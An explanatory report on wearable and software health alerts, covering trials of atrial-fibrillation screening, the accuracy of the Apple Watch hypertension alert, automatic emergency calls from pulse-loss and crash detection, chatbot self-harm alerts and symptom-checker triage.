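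| Trial | People | Follow-up | AF diagnosed, screening against usual care | Strokes, screening against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQUAL (watch) | 437 | 6 months | 9.6% against 2.3% | 1 person against 0 |
| LOOP (implant) | 6,004 | 5.4 years | 31.8% against 12.2% | 4.5% against 5.6%* |
| GUARD-AF (patch) | 11,905 | 15 months | 5.0% against 3.3% | 0.7% against 0.6% |
| AMALFI (patch) | 5,040 | 2.5 years | 6.8% against 5.4% | 2.7% against 2.5% |

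*Includes clots that lodged elsewhere in the body.

LOOP had the best chance of showing a benefit, because the implants found so much AF and nearly 30% of the people with implants started an anticoagulant. Strokes and other clots were 20% less common than with usual care, but the margin of error runs from a 39% reduction to a 5% increase, so there may be a worthwhile benefit or none. Major bleeding was slightly more common, at 4.3% against 3.5%, but that difference may also be due to chance.

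The patch trials provide less evidence about strokes. The GUARD-AF researchers had planned to enrol 52,000 people but stopped early during the pandemic. In AMALFI, screening added an average of only two weeks of anticoagulant treatment per person over two and a half years, so a large fall in strokes was unlikely. Doctors also found AF in many of the unscreened patients through ordinary care, which partly closed the gap in diagnoses between the two groups.

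The one positive result comes from STROKESTOP (2021), a Swedish trial. Svennberg and colleagues randomly chose half of about 28,000 people aged 75 or 76 and invited them to take short ECGs at home for two weeks. Only 51% of those invited took part. After about seven years, 31.9% of the invited group had died or had a stroke, another dangerous clot or a serious bleed, compared with 33.0% of those not invited. That is about one fewer person for every 90 invited, and the difference was barely statistically significant. Deaths from any cause made up much of the total, so the result is weak evidence that screening prevented strokes specifically.

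### Treating short episodes

Screening might prevent little harm because it finds too little AF or because the AF it finds is not very dangerous. Two trials have tested the second explanation by giving anticoagulants to people whose pacemakers or other implants had recorded short episodes that no one had confirmed on an ordinary ECG.

NOAH-AFNET 6 (Kirchhof et al., 2023) compared the anticoagulant edoxaban with a placebo, or with aspirin in patients who had another reason to take it. The 2,536 patients were 78 years old on average and had episodes lasting at least six minutes. Strokes, other clots and cardiovascular deaths occurred at a rate of 3.2% a year with edoxaban and 4.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Deaths and major bleeds were more frequent with edoxaban, at 5.9% a year compared with 4.5%, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Only about 1% of patients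 in each group had a stroke each year.

ARTESiA, which Healey and colleagues published soon afterwards, was larger and lasted longer. It compared apixaban with aspirin in 4,012 patients whose longest episode of atrial fibrillation lasted between six minutes and 24 hours. The rate of strokes and other clots was 0.78% a year with apixaban and 1.24% with aspirin. Among patients who were taking their assigned drug, the rate of major bleeds was 1.71% a year with apixaban and 0.94% with aspirin. For every 1,000 people treated for a year, apixaban prevented about five more strokes or other clots than aspirin and caused about eight more major bleeds.

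The trials' results for stroke are compatible, although the trials appear to contradict each other. McIntyre and colleagues (2024) combined them and found that anticoagulants reduced strokes from blocked arteries by about a third and increased major bleeding by about 60%. Preventing five strokes while causing eight major bleeds may still be worthwhile, because a stroke is more likely to cause permanent disability, but the case for treatment is much weaker than it is for ordinary AF.

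### The overdiagnosis argument

Overdiagnosis means correctly finding a condition that would never have harmed the person. It is a separate problem from false alarms, and a more accurate watch would not solve it. Someone who has a few hours of atrial fibrillation a year without symptoms might never have a stroke, but the diagnosis can lead to some worry and a lifelong prescription for blood thinners, which raise the risk of bleeding.

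EBSCO's editors reject the comparison between AF and slow-growing prostate cancer, the textbook example of overdiagnosis. They argue that AF carries a stroke risk every year, so people who learn of it early have longer to benefit from treatment. They conclude that earlier detection likely leads to meaningfully fewer strokes in high-risk patients.

The argument is sound about the drug, since ARTESiA showed that anticoagulants work even when episodes are short. But it may overstate the benefit, because it takes the yearly risk from a score developed in people with ordinary AF, and people with short, device-detected AF appear to have a much lower risk. Patients in ARTESiA had an average score of about 4, twice the treatment threshold for men, yet only 1.24% of those taking aspirin had a stroke or clot each year.

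EQUAL's results allow a rough estimate for watches. Screening 1,000 similar patients would produce 73 extra diagnoses. If treatment affected those people as it did the patients in ARTESiA, treating them all for a year would prevent about 0.3 strokes and cause about 0.6 major bleeds. But if their untreated stroke risk was 3% a year and the drug cut it by two thirds, treatment would prevent about 1.5 strokes. Most of the disagreement about overdiagnosis is over which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

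The answer may differ between devices, partly because they detect AF episodes of different lengths. Van Gelder and colleagues (2017) found that people with pacemakers or defibrillators had a clearly higher stroke risk only after episodes longer than 24 hours. An Apple Watch sends a pulse alert only after more than an hour of AF, so it should miss many of the brief episodes that an implant records. AF detected by a watch might therefore be more dangerous on average, and more worth treating. EQUAL can't confirm this, because 30 seconds of AF on an ECG was enough for a diagnosis and patients could record an ECG whenever they had symptoms.

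The patient's other risks matter at least as much. In an analysis of ARTESiA, Lopes and colleagues (2024) divided patients by their CHA₂DS₂-VASc score. In patients who scored above 4, apixaban prevented about 13 strokes or clots per 1,000 people a year and caused about 7 major bleeds. In those who scored below 4, it prevented about 1 and caused about 3. The median score in EQUAL was 3, so at least half of its patients would have little to gain from treatment if their AF resembled the AF in ARTESiA. Treatment therefore does seem to work in high-risk people, but "high-risk" probably has to mean more than reaching the usual treatment threshold.

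### Screening recommendations

American and European bodies have drawn different conclusions from much the same evidence. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on preventive care, judged the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against AF screening in people aged 50 or over without symptoms. Winter told TCTMD that the European cardiologists' guideline supports screening from age 75, or from 65 in people with an additional risk factor for stroke, but contains no explicit instructions on how to do it.

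Age is a poor guide to who benefits, because it raises the risks of both stroke and bleeding. ACC's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that people aged 65 to 74 may gain more than the very old, because they bleed less on anticoagulants, lose more healthy years to a stroke and may see doctors less often. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with the ARTESiA analysis. People with higher stroke-risk scores gained most in that analysis, and the score rises with age.

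American cardiology guidelines from 2023 also take into account how long implant-detected AF lasts. They consider an anticoagulant reasonable after an episode of 24 hours or more in people at raised risk, leave more room for judgement with shorter episodes, and advise against treatment for episodes under five minutes. A watch that checks the pulse every few hours, and only when the wearer is still, can't measure duration well enough for doctors to apply these thresholds. They may therefore need a longer recording to decide on treatment, even when a single ECG has confirmed that the alert was right.

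## Why does the Apple Watch blood pressure alert miss most people with high blood pressure?

In Apple's validation study, the watch alerted 41% of people with undiagnosed high blood pressure and 8% of people without high blood pressure. It missed so many cases partly because Apple set the alert threshold high to limit false alarms. The watch also cannot measure blood pressure, so it looks for pulse patterns that tend to go with high blood pressure, and these overlap heavily between people with and without the condition. A wearer who gets no alert has learned little and still needs a check with a cuff.

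### How a watch without a cuff looks for high blood pressure

High blood pressure, or hypertension, rarely causes symptoms, but over the years it can lead to heart attacks, strokes and kidney disease. The watch checks for it using PPG, the same optical signal used for the irregular-pulse alert. For this alert, the software analyses how the blood vessels respond to each heartbeat, but it never shows the wearer a blood pressure reading.

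According to Apple's validation paper (2025), the watch records 60 seconds of pulse about every two hours, provided its motion sensor shows that the wearer is sitting still. A neural network reduces each recording to a set of features. Apple trained this network on pulse recordings alone, without blood pressure readings, using self-supervised learning, in which software finds patterns in unlabeled data.

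The second step, which was developed with cuff readings, uses simpler linear models to weigh the features and give each recording a risk score. According to Apple's summary for the US regulator (FDA, 2025), the first step was developed with data from over 86,000 people and the second with data from over 9,800. Finally, the software discards recordings made during sleep, averages the other scores over 30 days and sends an alert if the average is above the threshold. It then starts a new 30-day window.

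Someone awake for 16 hours a day could supply at most about 240 scores per window. Averaging that many should remove most of the random variation between recordings, but it can't correct a lasting mismatch between a person's pulse and their blood pressure. If the software can't distinguish the pulse of someone with hypertension from an ordinary one, that person's score will probably be low every month.

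Apple says it chose the threshold from a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve and prioritized high specificity, while still aiming to notify a significant share of people with hypertension.

### The validation study

Apple enrolled 2,229 adults with no diagnosis of hypertension. They wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure twice a day at home with an upper-arm cuff. Apple defined hypertension as an average of at least 130 for the upper number or 80 for the lower one. Of those enrolled, 1,863 provided enough usable data.

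| Average home blood pressure | People | Alerted | Share alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (below 120 and below 80) | 970 | 46 | 4.7% |
| Elevated (120–129 and below 80) | 308 | 53 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension (130–134 or 80–84) | 304 | 90 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension (135 or more, or 85 or more) | 281 | 151 | 53.7% |

The watch alerted 241 of the 585 people with hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It left alone 1,179 of the 1,278 others, a specificity of 92.3%. (Lin (2026), in *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, misprints the 241 as 214, which would make the sensitivity 37%.)

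The share of people alerted rises steadily with blood pressure, so the score is informative. Many of the errors are near the threshold for hypertension. More than half of the 99 false alarms went to people with elevated blood pressure, who Apple argues may also benefit from talking to a doctor. About half of the people with hypertension were at stage 1, within five points of the threshold. But borderline cases explain only part of the low sensitivity, because 130 of the 281 people at stage 2 also got no alert.

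Sensitivity is probably lower in ordinary use. Apple asked participants to wear the watch for at least 12 hours a day, and the analysis left out 366 people, some of whom had too little watch data. In daily life, people with too little data get no alert. If the 366 had hypertension as often as the others and none of them received an alert, sensitivity would fall to about 34%. That estimate is pessimistic because some of the 366 were left out for missing cuff readings instead, and they might have received alerts.

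Apple published these results itself, not in a journal, and the paper leaves out important details. Folmsbee, in *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension*, asks where the participants came from, how reliably they took their readings and whether they knew what the watch had found. At least one figure in Apple's paper must also be wrong, because it lists women as 43.1% of those enrolled and 54.5% of those analysed, which would mean about 960 women in the full group and 1,015 in a subset of it.

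### A high threshold or a weak signal?

If Apple set the alert's threshold to catch 80% of people with hypertension, it would also alert roughly 36% of people without it. This estimate assumes that the scores of people with and without hypertension form two bell curves of equal width. The published error rates then put the centres of the curves only about 1.2 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures a curve's spread), so the two groups' scores overlap considerably.

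Apple's sleep apnoea notification also misses some cases in order to limit false alarms, but it has a better signal to work with. People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing, or breathe too shallowly, during the night. The watch's motion sensor detects the small wrist movements that accompany these interruptions, and the software looks for a consistent pattern over 30 days. In Apple's 2024 validation study, the notification had a sensitivity of 66.3% for moderate or severe apnoea and a specificity of 98.5%. It caught about nine in ten severe cases but little more than four in ten moderate ones.

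If 100 in every 1,000 wearers had moderate or severe apnoea, those rates would produce 66 correct alerts, 34 missed warnings and about 14 false alarms. Like the blood pressure alert, the apnoea alert would miss more people than it wrongly alarmed. But it catches a larger share of cases and wrongly alarms a smaller share of people without the condition, and a difference in thresholds can't explain both. On the same bell-curve assumption, an apnoea alert with a specificity of 92.3% would catch about 88% of cases, compared with 41% for the blood pressure alert. The comparison is inexact because the two studies had different mixes of mild and severe disease, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the weak blood pressure signal is a large part of the problem.

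Better algorithms may reduce the number of missed cases. Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors* introduced a rival smartwatch system in November 2026, and *Nature* has published a paper on it. Google's watches had started offering blood pressure trends that September (Mehta, 2026, *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*). The new system reportedly detects 65.8% of cases (Koumpouras, 2026, *Η AI της Google απογειώνει τα smartwatches*). That figure alone doesn't show that Google has a better signal, because a lower threshold would also raise sensitivity.

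Apple's error rates may change too, since they are for the version from September 2025. An upgrade was under FDA review in August 2026, according to *watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better* (Christoffel, 2026).

### Who is more likely to be missed

Age and weight affect the alert even among people with similar blood pressure. Among participants with hypertension, those under 60 were 31% less likely to get an alert than older ones, after adjustment for blood pressure and other traits. Those with a body mass index of 30 or less were 33% less likely to get one than heavier participants. Older and heavier people also had more false alarms.

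Apple suggests that these groups may have more advanced disease or higher-risk blood vessels. The alert is least likely to detect hypertension in younger, leaner people, and doctors may also be less likely to suspect it in them.

Apple's summary for the FDA also reports no clinically meaningful difference by sex, race or skin tone, and calls the results for Asian participants "on par" with others' after adjustment. The study was too small to support that. After adjustment, non-Asian participants with hypertension were an estimated 42% more likely to get an alert than Asian ones, with a margin of error from 14% less likely to 135% more likely. For lighter skin compared with the two darkest types, the estimate is 11% more likely, with a margin from 16% less to 47% more. These figures are compatible with equal performance, but also with a substantial disadvantage for Asian or dark-skinned wearers.

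### What happens over a year of wear

The 92.3% specificity applies to a single 30-day window, but the watch repeats the test for as long as the feature stays on. If errors were independent from one window to the next, the specificity over six windows would be about 62% (0.923⁶), so about 38% of people without hypertension would have at least one false alarm.

Apple's longer study analysed six windows for each participant over two years. Of the 187 people without hypertension, 86.4% had no alert in any window (margin of error 80.2% to 92.5%). Among the 121 people with normal blood pressure, the figure was 92.5%, compared with the 75% expected if errors in different windows were independent. Most people who had a false alarm got it in the first month, and new false alarms tended to become rarer after that.

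False alarms therefore cluster in the same people, as expected if some healthy people have a pulse that the software always classifies as a sign of hypertension, so a second alert adds much less evidence than it seems to. A cuff reading is a better check because it doesn't depend on the same signal.

Apple analysed six windows, but a year contains about twelve. In its data, about 8% of people without hypertension would have had a false alarm after one window and 14% after six, an average increase of just over one percentage point per extra window. At that rate, about 21% would have had one after a year. New false alarms were becoming rarer, so the true figure is probably between 14% and 21%, though 187 people is a small sample.

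Missed warnings may also cluster in the same people. If errors were independent from one window to the next, the watch would catch 96% of people with hypertension within six windows. The FDA's document gives no long-term sensitivity to check this against, but someone whose scores are too low to trigger an alert one month is likely to have low scores the next. A year without an alert may therefore be only slightly more reassuring than a month without one.

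### The rates applied to American adults

In February 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an analysis by Jordana Cohen, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues. They applied Apple's error rates to national health survey data on adults who were eligible for the feature and had no known hypertension. MedTech Dive reports that, overall, about 69% of people who got an alert would have hypertension, as would about 21% of those who didn't. The figures for separate groups come from University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood Pressure*.

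| Group | Chance of hypertension before using the watch | After an alert | Without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Black, non-Hispanic | 36% | 75% | 26% |

The differences between groups come entirely from prevalence, because the analysis used the same sensitivity and specificity for everyone. That simplification affects the estimates for older people. For example, a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 86% in people over 60 would fit Apple's adjusted ratios. With those values, the chance of hypertension in that group would be about 76% after an alert and 30% without one, so an alert would be a little less reliable than the table suggests, and not getting one would be a little more reassuring.

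Undiagnosed hypertension is far more common than undiagnosed atrial fibrillation, which changes the balance of errors. The overall results imply a prevalence of about 29%. At that rate, the first window would produce about 120 correct alerts, 55 false alarms and 170 missed warnings per 1,000 wearers. Correct alerts would outnumber false alarms about two to one, and missed warnings would outnumber them about three to one.

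Before the launch, Apple projected that the feature would find more than a million undiagnosed cases within a year, according to Medical Economics (2025). At the same rates, a million correct alerts would come with about 1.4 million missed cases and 450,000 false alarms.

### False reassurance

Cohen told Healthcare Brew's *Wearable hypertension alerts aren’t meeting their promise, experts say* (2026) that several patients had responded to a diagnosis of hypertension with "Well, my watch didn't alert me!" People may take the lack of an alert as a normal result and skip a cuff check. However, a person aged 60 or over who gets no alert still has a one-in-three chance of having hypertension.

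Cohen, Brady and colleagues (2026) judged the feature "not suitable for large-scale, reliable hypertension screening" in their *Hypertension* editorial, *Apple Watch for Hypertension Screening*. They argued that a screening test should be good at ruling a disease out, a point quoted in The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert*. Cuff measurements in a clinic also miss cases, but fewer. In a 2023 study cited by Healthcare Brew, careful office measurements identified 71% of people with undiagnosed hypertension.

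Apple anticipated this kind of criticism in its 2025 paper, where it contrasts the feature with "a screening or diagnostic test" because it works passively, in the background of a general consumer product. Apple also tells users during set-up that not everyone with hypertension will get a notification. This defence is reasonable where the alternative is no test at all, but it depends on wearers remembering the warning months later. In the same paper, Apple claims that the feature notifies "nearly half" of users with hypertension, which is generous for a sensitivity of 41%.

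The harm from false reassurance depends on what wearers do when they get no alert, which the *JAMA* analysis did not measure. Of every 1,000 wearers with undiagnosed hypertension, 412 would get an alert in the first window and 588 would not. If half of the 412 then got a diagnosis they would otherwise have missed, that would be 206 extra diagnoses. To cancel that gain, 206 of the 588, or 35%, would have to skip a check that would have found their hypertension. That seems unlikely, since many of them weren't having regular checks anyway. But the evidence on false reassurance is mostly anecdotal, and even a net gain would leave some people worse off.

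### Whether people can get care

Folmsbee, who works in primary care in Chicago, thinks the debate about error rates overlooks how hard it is to get an appointment. In an example with 10 million users, 20% of them with undiagnosed hypertension, the watch would correctly alert 820,000 people and falsely alert 640,000. Folmsbee argues that changing the sensitivity or specificity would change these numbers but wouldn't make it easier to see a doctor. All 1.46 million people would compete for appointments in a system that already keeps acutely ill patients waiting for months.

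Cohen sees false alarms as much less of a burden. She told Healthcare Brew that, at worst, a false alarm sends someone for a blood pressure check they were supposed to have anyway. She thinks finding more cases of hypertension matters more than avoiding false alarms.

The disagreement is partly about what happens right after an alert. According to Lin, the notification encourages people to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days and then consult their doctor. People who own or can borrow a cuff may be able to identify a false alarm without taking up an appointment, while those who go straight to a clinic add to the queue Folmsbee describes.

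Folmsbee is right that an alert can't lower anyone's blood pressure without treatment. But error rates matter, because 44% of the extra demand in the example comes from false alarms. If appointments are scarce, an alert with fewer false alarms would leave more appointments for people who are ill.

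## What happens when a device calls for help by itself?

A device that calls emergency services can help someone who is unconscious and alone, but its false alarms take up the time of dispatchers and rescuers as well as the wearer. Google's Pixel Watch can place such a call when it no longer detects a pulse. In tests it caught about two thirds of simulated cardiac arrests and made one unintended call in almost 22 years of combined wear. Even at that rate, most of the watch's calls are probably false, because cardiac arrest is so rare. A countdown lets a conscious user cancel the call, which works well on a watch but much less well on a phone deep in a skier's pocket.

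### Why the call can't wait for a second test

Alerts for atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure leave the next step to the wearer, who has time to take an ECG or borrow a cuff. But someone in cardiac arrest loses consciousness within seconds, and each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by 7% to 10%, according to *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025). The device therefore has to call for help before anyone has confirmed the emergency.

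Shah and Sunshine, who work at Google, estimate that half to three quarters of cardiac arrests outside hospital are unwitnessed. In the Seattle area, 20% of people survive a witnessed arrest and 4% survive an unwitnessed one. Shah and Sunshine calculate from this difference that giving six unwitnessed victims a "witness" would save one life. Their figure is probably too optimistic, because a bystander can start chest compressions at once. A watch can only summon an ambulance, and the crew may take several minutes to arrive and then be locked out.

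### From a lost pulse to a call

The feature is off until the wearer turns it on. Shah and Sunshine describe the first three stages below, and Google's user manual, *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), gives the timing of the rest.

1. The optical sensor records a sudden, large drop in the pulse signal while the motion sensor shows that the wearer is still.
2. A neural network uses both signals to estimate the probability that the pulse has stopped.
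3. The watch switches on extra lights, with other wavelengths and strengths, to look for a weak pulse.
4. The watch vibrates and asks if the wearer is OK. For 15 seconds, a tap, a movement or a returning pulse cancels the alert.
5. A loud sound starts, along with a 20-second countdown. Moving the wrist no longer cancels the call, so the wearer has to tap the screen.
6. The watch calls emergency services and plays a message with its approximate location, saying that it detected no pulse and got no response.

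The check-in and countdown add 35 seconds. If a real victim's chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% a minute, that wait would lower it by about 4% to 6%.

### Testing without real cardiac arrests

Researchers would need millions of years of combined watch wear to record a few hundred cardiac arrests as they happened. Google's team instead put watches on patients whose doctors were briefly stopping their hearts to test implanted defibrillators. The pulse signal at the wrist looked much the same when a tourniquet cut off blood to a healthy arm, so the team used tourniquets for most of the development and testing. Stunt actors simulated the falls. Google's senior clinical lead describes this work in Android Central's *Here's how Google's medical team envisions the future of wearable health*.

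The study in *Nature* found a sensitivity of 67%, according to Hackaday's *Pixel Watch 3's Loss Of Pulse Detection* (2025). Google's clearance summary (FDA, 2025) gives 69% for 135 participants, or 64.5% after adjustment for performance following a simulated collapse. The lower figure may be closer to real use, since people who lose their pulse while standing will fall, and the software needs the wearer to be still. The summary also lists hand and finger movements during the pulseless period as a limitation.

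The sensitivity of these watches in real cardiac arrests is unknown. In *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch* (January 2026), van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues described what they believed was the first detailed case of a watch detecting a spontaneous arrest, in a patient at the end of life. They note that developers have built these algorithms largely on simulated or induced arrests. Missed cases are also hard to count, because someone who dies alone after their watch fails to call for help is unlikely to appear in any study of the product.

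A more sensitive detector is possible, at least in hospital. Medical Design Development's *New Smart Technology in a Wearable Wristband May Detect Cardiac Arrest* reports that a medical wristband detected 92% of 59 cardiac arrests but produced nine false positives in 125 hours, or one every 14 hours. The patients and methods were too different for a direct comparison with Google's watch, but no emergency service could cope with consumer devices that called at that rate.

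### The false calls, multiplied

Errors add up when a sensor is always on. In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, a specificity of 95.5% meant more than five false alarms an hour. Google's feature has a specificity of 99.965% per day, which means one false call in about eight years of wear. The table scales the rates per year of wear to a million wearers.

| Where the rate comes from | Calls | Calls a year from a million wearers |
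|---|---|---|
| One validation study | 1 false call in 7.75 years of wear | 129,000 |
| Two studies combined (*Nature*) | 1 unintended call in 21.67 years of wear | 46,000 |
| Real use, reported to the FDA | 1 call, true or false, in 75 years of wear | 13,300 |

The first two rows probably count the same call over different periods. With a single event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one call in 4 years to one in 850. The third row is likely the best guide to ordinary use, although the FDA summary doesn't give the number of calls it is based on. According to UniSR's *Loss of Pulse* (2026), Jake Sunshine of Google said in May 2026 that false positives had been rarer since launch than in the earlier research, and that emergency services had not complained about excess calls. That agrees with the FDA figure, but Sunshine gave no numbers. The lack of complaints is weak evidence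 because the watches are spread over 16 countries.

Even at the lowest of the three rates, few calls would be for a real cardiac arrest. Android Central reports that about 350,000 people a year in the United States have a cardiac arrest outside hospital, which is roughly 1,000 in every million. If a million wearers had arrests at that rate and the watch caught two thirds of them, about 670 of the 13,300 calls would be correct, a positive predictive value of 5%. The true value is probably lower, because wearers are younger than average and Google says the feature is not intended for people with a known high risk of sudden cardiac death, such as those with coronary artery disease.

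A predictive value of 5% might still be good enough. Suppose half of the 670 people had no witness and the watch raised their survival from 4% to 20%. It would save about 54 lives a year and make some 12,600 false calls, or about 235 for each life saved. If each false call took five minutes of a dispatcher's time, that would be about 20 hours of work per life saved, which seems well worth it. If each tied up an ambulance for an hour, that would be 235 ambulance hours per life saved, and other patients might wait longer.

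### What the countdown corrects

False detections can occur when someone falls asleep on an arm and restricts its blood flow, or takes the watch off without the sensor detecting it. Most never reach a dispatcher because the wearer clears the watch's check-in first. In one of Google's studies, wearers cleared 15 of 16 check-ins. In real use they cleared more than 98%, which means at least 50 check-ins for every call. If wearers couldn't cancel, a million watches would place at least 670,000 calls a year instead of 13,300.

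The countdown works as an excellent second test for cardiac arrest. Anyone who can tap the screen has a pulse, so a response shows that the alarm was false. An unconscious person can't respond, so the countdown should rarely cancel a correct call, though an involuntary movement might do so during the first 15 seconds. The countdown doesn't help when the sensors fail to detect an arrest.

### Breathing emergencies

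In August 2026, Google introduced a related feature, Breathing Emergency Detection, for the Pixel Watch 4 and 5. It looks for a dangerous fall in blood oxygen, which can follow an overdose, choking or severe pneumonia. *How your Pixel Watch steps in if you stop breathing* (Rudrapatna and Gadh, 2026) explains that the software first checks that the wearer is barely moving and not changing altitude rapidly. The watch then vibrates, sounds an alarm and counts down 30 seconds before it calls emergency services. It also messages the wearer's emergency contacts.

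The feature stops working once the wearer has been asleep for 30 minutes. Google chose this limit to reduce false alarms from sleep apnoea, which can make oxygen fall repeatedly during the night. People with undiagnosed apnoea might otherwise set off the alarm night after night. To avoid these false calls, Google accepted that the feature would miss emergencies during much of the night, when wearers are least likely to notice trouble or have anyone watching. A motion sensor also may not distinguish an overdose from sleep.

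Google also excludes people with chronically low oxygen, many of whom have lung disease and would be at high risk in a breathing emergency. In Tom's Guide's *Google PM says the Pixel Watch 5 is like an 'airbag'* (2026), Sunshine says the software looks for "sudden drops" from a recently normal level, so it may be less suited to a slow decline. Thng (2026) writes in *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* that body mass index, disordered breathing during sleep, blood flow to the skin and wrist tattoos can make false triggers more likely.

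Google tested the algorithm on hundreds of thousands of hours of everyday data and on volunteers whose oxygen levels were lowered by specialists in a laboratory. Its launch announcements do not include the algorithm's sensitivity or its rate of false calls. The feature has the CE mark required for sale in Europe and is available in countries including Germany, France and the UK, but the FDA has not evaluated it.

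### Crash alerts from the ski slopes

Apple's crash detection can raise false alarms when people use it in a setting it wasn't designed for, such as skiing. Introduced in autumn 2022 on the iPhone 14 and new watches, it combines motion, location, air pressure and sound to recognise a severe car crash, and the user has 20 seconds to cancel the call. Skiers also stop abruptly and fall hard. The Colorado Sun reports that dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automatic calls from four ski areas in one December weekend, and none involved an emergency. Even so, 71 false calls in a row are compatible with up to about 4% of such calls being real. Other resort areas in the state were each getting 15 to 30 automatic calls a day.

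A skier who doesn't notice the countdown often misses the dispatcher's return call too. In Summit County, a deputy then contacts the ski patrol, who go to check the coordinates. Dispatch centres take 911 calls in the order they arrive, so a false automatic call can delay the answer to a real one. Cook County, Minnesota, has only one dispatcher on duty at a time and had spent nearly 30 staff hours on false calls, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. Emergency services in a resort area of Nagano, Japan, counted 134 false calls in under six weeks, "mainly" from crash detection (Digital Trends). Livermore Fire, an American fire department, also lists roller coasters, intense sports and dropped phones as causes.

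Apple changed the software in iOS 16.1.2 and watchOS 9.2, and sent staff to Summit County's call centre, according to MacRumors (2023). Both updates came out before the end of 2022. The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* reports that the county's automatic crash calls still rose from 111 in November to 338 in December and 524 in January. The changes may have helped anyway, since more people were probably skiing in January and more of them probably owned the new phone, but nobody can tell without a count of skiers carrying the devices. The centre's interim director, Trina Dummer, said the volume was "desensitizing us a little bit", which is worrying because a dispatcher who expects a false alarm may respond more slowly to a real crash.

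Dispatchers in Utah, who were getting only three to five crash alerts a day, asked skiers to leave the feature on. One supervisor pointed out that someone could hit a tree and lie unconscious out of sight of other skiers (AppleInsider). The disagreement with Colorado may have as much to do with the number of calls as with principle.

Real rescues tend to involve that kind of victim. In June 2026, firefighters in Eugene, Oregon, freed a driver trapped on a steep embankment after the driver's watch alerted 911, according to KLCC's *Smartwatch crash detection leads to rescue on steep embankment in South Eugene* (2026). A year earlier, an iPhone called for help after its owner's car rolled 330 feet down a Welsh mountainside, as Highways News' *One life saved, one wasted call-out* describes. These stories show that the feature can work, but not how often it does, because crashes that a device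 misses rarely make the news.

Calls that people trigger by hand can be less reliable than automatic ones. Many newer cars in Europe have eCall, which dials the emergency number after a serious crash or when someone presses a button. The RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) reports that about a third of automatic calls in the UK in 2024 were false, compared with about three quarters of manual ones. Cars may also do better than phones because their crash sensors are fixed to the vehicle, whereas a phone has to infer that its owner is in one. Alarms for older people have a similar problem with buttons. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* reports that a Czech service received 4,409 alarms, all but 300 of them from a button, and that 55% of the total were accidental.

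One dispatcher told a local station that users who call by accident can halve the time needed to resolve the call by staying on the line, EMS1 reports.

### When a chatbot company contacts someone else

Some chatbot companies alert a parent, or a contact the user has chosen, when a conversation suggests a risk of self-harm. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced these alerts for parents whose accounts are linked to their teenagers' accounts. Software flags the conversation, a small team of trained staff reviews it, and the parent gets a message if the reviewers see signs of acute distress. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that some alerts would be false but gave no error rates.

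A cancel button would make little sense here. A tap on a watch proves that the wearer has a pulse, but a teenager who writes "I'm fine" may still be in danger and may have good reason to hide it. Instead of a countdown, human reviewers check for false alarms. They can distinguish a short story about suicide from a plan, but they need longer than 35 seconds, and the review requires strangers to read a private conversation. A false alert also reveals something that the person may have told nobody else, and even a correct one could make matters worse if home is part of the problem. Teenagers who expect an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot, which would leave the software with less to detect. The argument for alerts despite these drawbacks is that a parent who knows of the danger can act on it, for instance by staying with the child or removing medicines from the house.

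## Do symptom checkers send people to the right level of care?

Symptom checkers recommended the right level of care in 57% of test cases in the first large audit of them. Their most common error is to send people with minor complaints to a doctor or hospital, but they also miss roughly a quarter of emergencies. Individual products score from about 12% to 90%, depending partly on how researchers test them. The effect on health services is less clear, because users ignore much of the advice. When England introduced an online checker alongside its telephone advice line, calls to the line did not fall.

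### How a checker reaches its advice

Users enter their age, sex and main complaint into a symptom checker, then answer a series of fixed questions. The checker uses written rules or a probabilistic model to turn their answers into a level of urgency, a list of possible conditions, or both.

Önler, Serin and Caglar built a rule-based app for a Turkish emergency department and describe it in *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* (2026). The user picks one of 11 complaints, such as headache or chest pain. The app first asks about signs of a very urgent problem, and a single yes puts the user in the "very urgent" category. If every answer is no, it asks about less urgent signs in the same way. Users with pain but no warning signs then rate the pain on a slider from 0 to 10, and 5 or more counts as urgent. The slider starts at 5, so anyone who confirms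 it without moving it gets an urgent rating.

Symptomate, a free public website, uses a probabilistic model instead. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the website's maker, write in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* that the model covers more than 900 diseases and 1,800 symptoms. As the user answers questions, the software estimates how likely each condition is and picks the follow-up question that should be most informative. It also estimates the right level of urgency, from self-care to an ambulance.

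The most likely diagnosis is a poor guide to urgency when a common complaint can have a rare but dangerous cause. About 95% of back pain in primary care has no specific cause, according to *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* (Sutaria, Devakumar and colleagues, 2025). A checker that always diagnosed ordinary back pain would be right about 95% of the time and miss every dangerous case. Doctors guard against this by asking about "red flags", symptoms that point to a serious cause. For example, loss of bladder control can mean that something is pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine.

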